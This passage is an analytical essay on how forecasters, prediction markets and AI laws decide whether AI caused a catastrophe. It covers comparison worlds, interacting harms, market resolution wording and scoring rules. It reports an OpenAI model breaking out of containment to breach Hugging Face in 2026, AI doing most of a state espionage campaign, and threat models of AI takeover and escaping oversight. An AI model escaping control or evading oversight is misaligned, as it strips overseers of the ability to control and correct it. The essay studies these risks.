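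Random assignment separates AI's effect from that of the biotechnology boom because both groups are exposed to the same advances. But the trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, and it tested models from mid-2025. It also measured only laboratory skill, which is one of several things an attacker needs. When forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median probability of an outbreak rose to 0.7%. They expected the risk only to about double if people with AI succeeded five times as often as those without, and that forecast is conditional on the imagined result.

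### Choosing a world without AI

To estimate what AI has caused, we need to compare the world with how it would have been without AI. Climate scientists have temperature records from before most of the warming, and they know which gases to remove from their simulations. AI forecasters have no comparable model of society, and they haven't agreed on what to remove from one to represent a world without AI.

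*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes one of the few explicit comparisons of risk with and without AI coaching. It estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic by multiplying the number of people at various levels of training by the share who could make a virus and the share who would try, among other factors. If AI could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, the estimate would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The number of people able to make a virus would grow 11-fold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that most of the newly able people are less likely to try. The median estimates from eleven reviewers were 0.1% without the coaching and 0.6% with it.

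AI's implied share of the risk is 85% for Righetti and 83% for the reviewers. These are causal estimates because the model changes only what AI is supposed to affect, but they depend on highly uncertain inputs. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI coaching is 0.15% to 13%. The comparison world also contains AI, but not AI that can coach an attacker.

Other comparison worlds would give different shares. The next table returns to the 5% chance of a pandemic that kills at least 10% of people, again with invented numbers.

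| Comparison world | Chance of the pandemic | Share of the 5% assigned to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever develops AI | 2% | 60% |
| AI has much stronger safeguards | 2.5% | 50% |
| AI stops improving in 2026 | 3.5% | 30% |
| One AI company never releases its models | 4.9% | 2% |

The last share is small because terrorists could use a rival's model instead. If ten companies were in the same position, each could truthfully say that it had made almost no difference. Their separate shares would total 20%, although removing all ten companies might remove most of the 60%.

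Lewis's theory suggests choosing as the comparison world the one most similar to the actual world in which the cause is absent. This usually means keeping history the same until just before the cause occurs. That works well for a gunshot, but AI has developed over decades, so there is no single moment to remove it. If it vanished just before a pandemic in 2060, hospitals that relied on it would stop working. If nobody had ever developed it, the world of 2060 would have a different economy and would lack any vaccines that AI had helped discover.

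We also have to decide what would replace AI. In the nuclear example, an older computer or a tired officer might have given the president the same false report. The AI system's report passes the but-for test if we assume a reliable replacement, but may fail it if we assume an unreliable one.

### Harms that interact

Forecasters who estimate the risk from each route separately can miss catastrophes that no single route would produce alone. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) argues that AI could cause disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and extreme inequality, and that these would make one another worse by weakening society's ability to respond. Inequality could cause unrest, constant emergencies could exhaust governments, and people who no longer trust any source of information could struggle to agree on what to do. The result could be a lasting dictatorship or a gradual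 transfer of control to AI systems. A weakened society would also be less able to stop an AI takeover.

Suppose two such harms each have an independent 10% chance of becoming severe. One severe harm alone has a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, and both together have a 30% chance. A forecaster who studies each harm in isolation gets 0.1% for each and 0.2% in total. The correct total is 0.48%, and more than half of it comes from the 1% of cases in which both harms are severe.

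Bales notes that we have to avoid double counting when we attribute damage to separate harms. This matters less if AI causes all of them, because the whole catastrophe then counts as AI-caused under most rules. Attribution is harder when AI weakens society and something else kills people. Suppose years of AI-enabled cyberattacks have left hospitals barely working, and a natural virus that would have killed 3% of people kills 12%. If the threshold for a catastrophe is 10% of people dying, AI is a but-for cause of the catastrophe and of three-quarters of the deaths, but most people would probably call the virus the main cause.

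Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, and deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, such as better defenses against cyberattacks. Interactions can also reduce harm, since a dramatic accident might lead to strict regulation that prevents later disasters, as some of the Institute's panelists expected. A forecaster who accounts for interactions therefore has to estimate how often one harm would make another worse and how often it would prompt people to prevent the other.

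## Who decides that AI was the cause

A forecasting platform has to settle its questions in public, and nobody can simply look up whether AI caused a disaster. The people who write the questions therefore name a source that will settle them, such as a court, an accident investigator or a newspaper. This turns a forecast about AI into a forecast of what that source will publish:

P(Yes) = P(*C*) × P(source blames AI, given *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(source blames AI, given not *C*)

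Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI causes a disaster of the required size by the deadline. If AI is responsible, a cautious court has a 40% chance of blaming it in time. If AI isn't responsible, the court has a 1% chance of blaming it anyway. The forecaster should then put the chance that the court blames AI by the deadline at 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.01, or about 9%. If a newspaper article blaming AI is enough to settle the question, the two chances might be 95% and 15%, and the answer rises to 31%. With these invented numbers, the same forecaster should give very different answers to two questions about the same disaster.

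Slow investigations also lower risk estimates. Climate scientists took two years to resolve their disagreement about the Russian heatwave of 2010. If a question requires a published finding by December 31, 2035, a disaster that autumn may come too late to count, even if everyone later agrees that AI caused it.

### Causal wording on forecasting platforms

Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* takes its definition of loss of life from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which catalogs risks from AI. The question requires an official report, or an article in a major newspaper or news agency, to attribute at least 1,000 deaths to one incident or "a clearly linked chain of incidents". The report or article must identify the use or misuse of AI as a primary cause, and can't blame only human error or other equipment. The AI must also be directly involved, for example by controlling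 a vehicle or giving an instruction that people follow. A recommendation algorithm that worsens mental health in general wouldn't count unless an investigation tied a specific death toll to it.

In early 2026 this market stood at 73%, with only six traders. One bought Yes, linked to a New York Times article about AI weapons in Ukraine, and predicted that such weapons would kill more than 1,000 people within ten years. The criteria include deliberate deaths, so a weapon that worked as its operators intended could resolve the market to Yes. The 73% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a deadly AI malfunction.

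Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts a military strike only if the operators didn't intend it and it wouldn't have happened under manual control. Any incident must pass the but-for test, meaning it wouldn't have happened without the AI, and must be a single event that resulted directly from what the AI decided, did or produced. Each death counts as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths would meet the $1 billion threshold, as would 60 deaths plus $400 million in other damage. In October 2025 the market gave a 25% chance of such an incident by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030.

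The question's creator decides what counts, and traders have asked about several difficult cases. One suggested that the event might already have happened, if a chatbot had written the bug in the CrowdStrike security software that crashed millions of computers in July 2024. The creator was reluctant to blame AI for code that a person had reviewed, edited and submitted, because "nobody blames AI for the bugs in their code". That reason depends on how people usually assign blame, which could change as AI writes more of the world's software. Under the but-for test, AI would be a cause of the outage if a chatbot had written the bug and a human programmer would have avoided it.

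For borderline cases, the creator planned to cancel the market for that year and return everyone's bets. This makes a fair price higher than the chance of a disaster that AI clearly caused. Suppose the chance of a clear Yes is 30%, a clear No 50% and a borderline case 20%. Traders who get their money back in borderline cases should ignore them, so a fair price is 30/80, or 37.5%. The creator later considered settling such cases at 50% instead, which would make the fair price 40%.

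Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* concerns at least a million deaths and has a much narrower causal rule. It excludes deaths from human decisions, including in war, when AI is "merely a tool or assistant". It also excludes incidents whose operators knowingly ignored the risk. The creator of the $1 billion question ruled the other way on a similar case, saying it would be "a clear YES" if people failed to check on an AI system as their contract required.

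The exclusion for known risks is odd in a question about rogue AI, because a literal reading would exclude the disasters that safety researchers have warned about most. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. If one of their systems then killed a million people, they could hardly claim they hadn't known of the risk. The question's creator probably meant specific risks, such as a known fault in one system. Eight traders gave a 10% chance of a qualifying disaster by 2035 and 78% by 2100, but we don't know how each of them read the clause.

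Another Manifold creator counts deaths that result from an AI's own goals, but not deaths that occur because an AI misunderstood its instructions. The creator compares the first kind to murder and the second to manslaughter. Under this rule, the crash of a full airliner wouldn't count if its AI pilot had misread an instruction, although an AI-piloted crash is the first example of a Yes in the $1 billion question. Someone would also have to establish what the AI's goals had been, perhaps from the records of a system that no longer exists.

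Questions on Metaculus have relied more on public opinion. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether such a disaster would be "widely attributed to an AI cyberattack" before 2025. Attribution alone determined whether AI counted as the cause, so blaming human hackers for an AI attack would have led to a No, and the reverse mistake could have led to a Yes. The 84 forecasters' final estimate was 0.5%, and the answer was No.

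Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked about attacks before 2025 that use large language models "in some important way". The detailed criteria, which Manifold's *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way* reproduces, don't define "important". They require credible sources to report an attack that uses language models and kills at least one person, does $10 million of damage, or stops a hospital, government facility or large company from functioning. A Manifold trader asked whether mass phishing would count if a model wrote more emails than a small team could. It's quite possible that a gang shut down a hospital in 2024 after getting in with an email that a chatbot had drafted, but the answer would still be No unless a credible source reported the chatbot's part.

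The Metaculus forecast ended at 0.4%, and the question resolved No. An otherwise identical Metaculus question with a deadline three months earlier had a median forecast of 35% from 32 forecasters, with the middle half of answers between 25% and 63%. An earlier deadline can't make an event more likely, and much of the gap may reflect when people answered, since the 0.4% was a last-minute forecast. A later version, Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025), required AI to play a causal role, which would presumably exclude an attack in which AI only corrected the grammar. Three forecasters gave that version 19%.

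### Questions settled or tested in 2026

At least one question of this kind has reached its deadline. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) required an attack on a G20 country's critical infrastructure to meet three conditions before July 1, 2026. AI had to play a substantial part, a government or an established security firm had to attribute the attack to a state, and the attack had to disrupt services, for example for two hours or more. The AI condition was met if credible reporting called the attack "AI-enabled", "AI-powered" or something similar, so a journalist's wording could have decided whether AI counted as a cause.

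The answer was No, and the 67 forecasters' final estimate was 4%. The result is weak evidence about how states use AI, because an attack that failed any one of the three conditions would not have counted. The question's background text mentions a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI do about 80–90% of the work. A similar campaign in 2026 would easily have met the conditions on AI and state involvement, but the answer would still have been No because the criteria exclude espionage that doesn't disrupt anything.

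In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios reported. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, a market on whether such an incident will cause over $100 million in damage during 2026, had stood at 25% in May. Its criteria, which an AI system wrote, define loss of control to include evading human oversight or acting in ways the developers didn't intend. The breach seems to fit that definition, so the answer would depend on how much damage it caused.

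The loss-of-control market requires damage "directly attributable" to the AI's behavior, which can include economic harm from market disruptions. If the victim of a breach spends $5 million on repairs and AI companies then lose $500 million in market value, that market might count the $500 million, while the $1 billion question generally excludes falls in share prices. The same breach could then be far above one market's threshold and far below the other's.

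### Deaths from safer cars

In December 2025 a trader asked the creator of the 1,000-death question whether a large fleet of self-driving cars would count if it was safer than human drivers but killed someone occasionally, and the total eventually reached 1,000. The creator said yes, but expected few people to die this way. The criteria now include an AI-written summary of that answer, and the summary adds that someone must blame the deaths on the AI system.

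Suppose human drivers kill one person per 100 million miles, self-driving cars kill one per 500 million, and the self-driving fleet drives 500 billion miles by 2035. The fleet would kill 1,000 people, while human drivers would have killed 5,000 over the same distance. With these invented numbers, AI could be "blamed for ≥1,000 deaths" even though it reduced total deaths by 4,000.

Improving the cars could even make a Yes more likely. If engineers halved the death rate and people responded by using the cars three times as much, the cars would kill 50% more people in total while saving many more than before.

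The but-for test gives different answers for individual deaths and for the total. Nearly everyone who dies in a self-driving crash would have survived if people had been driving, because human drivers would have crashed at other times and places and killed other people. AI is therefore a but-for cause of almost all 1,000 deaths, and it prevents almost all of the 5,000 that human drivers would have caused. The attributable fraction for all road deaths is 1 − 5,000/1,000, or −400%. A transport ministry deciding whether to allow the cars should care about the total, though a bereaved family would care about the individual death.

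Whether separate crashes form "a clearly linked chain" is also debatable. A faulty software update that caused 1,000 deaths in one week would be an obvious link. Crashes in different cities over ten years, some caused by rain and others by hidden pedestrians, have little in common except the manufacturer. Accident investigators usually report on one crash at a time, so a newspaper that kept a running total of the crashes might be the one to decide whether they are linked.

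The other Manifold questions would probably exclude the cars. The $1 billion question requires a single event. The rogue-AI question adds up deaths over 365 days, but it excludes risks that operators knew about, and companies that run such fleets know that some crashes will happen.

The cars and the weapons might help explain why the 73% is so high, though the six traders could also be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035. Multiplying the two medians gives about 31% by 2035, less than half of Manifold's figure, even though 50 deaths are enough to count as a major harm event.

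### Thresholds and verbs in law

Recent AI laws need causal rules too, and they combine them with thresholds much like those in forecasting questions.

| Law | Causal wording | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "materially contribute to" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| New York, RAISE Act, 2025 text | "caused or materially enabled by" | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
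| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | "materially contribute to" | Same as California |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | "directly or indirectly leads to" | One death, serious harm to one person's health, or certain other harms |

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's most advanced models will contribute to harm on this scale in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A California State Assembly committee analyzed an earlier draft that set the threshold at more than 100 people.

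New York's law changed more. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered harm that a developer had "caused or materially enabled". Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

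Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, bringing the law into line with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the lower threshold of more than 50 people and drops the special rule about other people's actions. It also excludes falls in share prices, which would rule out losses like those after the launch of DeepSeek.

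"Materially contribute" is a weaker requirement than "a primary cause", because several people and systems can contribute materially to one disaster. It may also be weaker than the but-for test, since a court might find that a chatbot contributed if it gave terrorists substantial help, even if they could have managed without it. The laws don't define "materially", so judges would have to decide what it means.

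But courts are unlikely to be the first to judge whether AI caused a harm. These definitions mainly determine which risks companies must assess and publish plans for, so developers have to estimate in advance which harms their models might contribute to. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The New York law expressly allows a developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. Anyone forecasting a public finding under these laws is therefore partly predicting what a company will admit.

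The breach of Hugging Face shows how the laws separate an AI system's conduct from the harm it does. An AI system that escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's computers appears to do two of the three things on the list. But the harm reaches the threshold only if the system also kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage.

European law covers much smaller events. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including those that cause a single death. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "directly or indirectly" as a but-for test. An incident is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. For example, if an AI system misreads a medical scan and leads a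 doctor to choose the wrong treatment, the misreading still counts as a cause of the harm, even though the doctor made the decision.

The words "in its concrete form" help when something else would have caused similar harm. In the earlier example, two terrorist groups' viruses each kill over a tenth of humanity, and one of the viruses was made with AI's help. That virus fails the ordinary but-for test because the other would have caused a catastrophe anyway. But most of the particular people it killed would have lived without it, so under the Commission's reading AI caused their deaths.

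The guidance limits the test to intended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and excludes harm from users' unexpected errors. It is still a draft, and European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the final version among the documents the Commission planned to develop in 2026. The reporting duty was due to apply from August 2026. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the EU has postponed its main requirements for many high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, so the duty may apply to few systems before then.

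### An AI-assisted pandemic under each rule

The rules for Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* consist of little more than the title and a three-month limit on the deaths. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that the most likely way for the market to resolve Yes was someone using AI short of superintelligence to create a pandemic. He asked, "Would that even count?", but nobody answered. Seven traders had bet on the market, which stood at 5%.

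The table applies each causal rule to the earlier example, in which terrorists cause a pandemic after a chatbot helps them grow a virus. Some of the rules come from questions about cyberattacks.

| Rule | Does the pandemic count? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-death question | Uncertain | Whether a report calls the chatbot a primary cause |
| $1 billion question | Probably not | The terrorists planned the attack and used AI as an assistant |
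| Rogue-AI question | No | AI was a tool for a human decision |
| "Widely attributed" to AI | Uncertain | Whom the public blames |
| Uses language models "in some important way" | Yes, if reported | The chatbot solved the problem that was stopping them |
| Press calls it "AI-enabled" | Yes, if reported | A journalist's description is enough |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Probably | Whether the help was expert-level and unavailable elsewhere |
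| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Possibly | Whether the developer could have foreseen and prevented it |
| European Commission's but-for test | Yes, if the misuse was foreseeable | The terrorists would have kept failing |

The chatbot does the same thing in every row. The European row covers only the causal test, because the draft guidance applies to high-risk systems, while general-purpose models fall under a separate reporting duty.

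The forecasting group Samotsvety avoids choosing a single cause by counting an event in every category it fits. If an army used a biological weapon invented by AI in a third world war, the event would count under AI, biological weapons and the war. This is a sensible way to handle joint causes, as long as nobody adds the categories together, which would count some events more than once.

The American laws exclude information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, and this exception could decide the case. Suppose the solution to the terrorists' problem is on page 300 of a virology textbook, but they hadn't found that page, or hadn't understood it, and would have gone on failing without the chatbot. The chatbot is a cause under the but-for test, which compares what these terrorists could do with and without it. The developer could still claim the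 exception, because the information was publicly available.

The creator of the $1 billion question made nearly the same distinction as the lawmakers. The answer would be No if terrorists used ChatGPT to build an ordinary bomb that they could have built from a manual, and Yes if ChatGPT invented a new kind of bomb that caused a much bigger explosion. Troubleshooting falls between these cases, because the chatbot doesn't invent anything, but the user needs more help than a manual gave.

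Many of the answers also depend on someone finding out that AI was involved. If the terrorists die in their own pandemic and nobody recovers their conversations with the chatbot, there will be no report, headline or court case about its role. The most destructive events may be the hardest to investigate, because they kill investigators and close laboratories.

### Bets that nobody can collect

Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable* includes a warning that an event with a billion deaths could keep the market itself from settling. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the 5% question, which is in effect about AI killing that many people while leaving Manifold working. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and half of catastrophes would also destroy the platform. Traders can collect only if the platform survives, so a fair price for Yes is 5/(5 + 90),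 or about 5.3%.

With extinction, the platform never survives to pay. Many forecasting contests use the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. If *p* is what a forecaster believes and *q* is what they report, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

If a forecaster believes the risk of extinction is *p* and reports *q*, their expected penalty under a quadratic scoring rule is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². This is smallest when *q* = *p*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. But the first term applies only if humanity dies out, when nobody is left to receive a score. Without it, the expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* = 0. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% and cares only about their score should therefore report zero.

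People who bet against extinction can collect, but they have to wait. A No share that costs 95 in 2026 and pays 100 in 2040 earns less than 0.4% a year, so few traders will bother to push the price of Yes lower. The Manifold user Scrooge McDuck concludes that prices in such markets aren't very informative and are more like opinion polls. That seems right, since many people who buy Yes must be doing it to express a view.

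The bad incentive is weaker for distant dates. Hardly anyone who forecasts extinction by 2100 expects to be alive then to check their score, so forecasters probably care more about being right, or about looking sensible to others now. The incentive should have the most effect on questions about the next few years, where a forecaster can expect to collect the reward for saying zero.

Reciprocal scoring, the method the 2022 tournament used for its long-range questions, replaces the missing outcome with other people's answers. In a simple version, an organizer divides forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and the organizer rewards those who come closest. The organizer doesn't have to wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, and a high forecast can earn as much as a low one. If forecasters expect the other group to study the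 evidence carefully and answer honestly, their best prediction is usually the conclusion they would reach by doing the same.

The method only works if people have that expectation. If both groups say 5% because they have read that AI researchers say 5%, everyone gets a perfect score whether the true risk is 0.5% or 50%. The method also gives people a reason to hide unusual opinions. Someone who believes the risk is 30% but expects a median of 3% will score best by predicting 3%. The organizers of the 2022 tournament also asked participants for their own beliefs, but rewarding them for predicting other people's answers gave them no direct reason to think hard about their own. Yudkowsky's early-closing market has a similar weakness, because traders profit by anticipating what later traders will pay.

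Reciprocal scoring can also change how forecasters interpret "caused by AI". Suppose a forecaster would blame AI for any pandemic that couldn't have happened without it, but expects the other group to count only disasters in which an AI system acts on its own. The forecaster can score better by using the definition they expect the other group to use. If most forecasters reason this way, a shared definition will determine the result, but nobody will have written it down, and readers of the published forecast may assume a different one.
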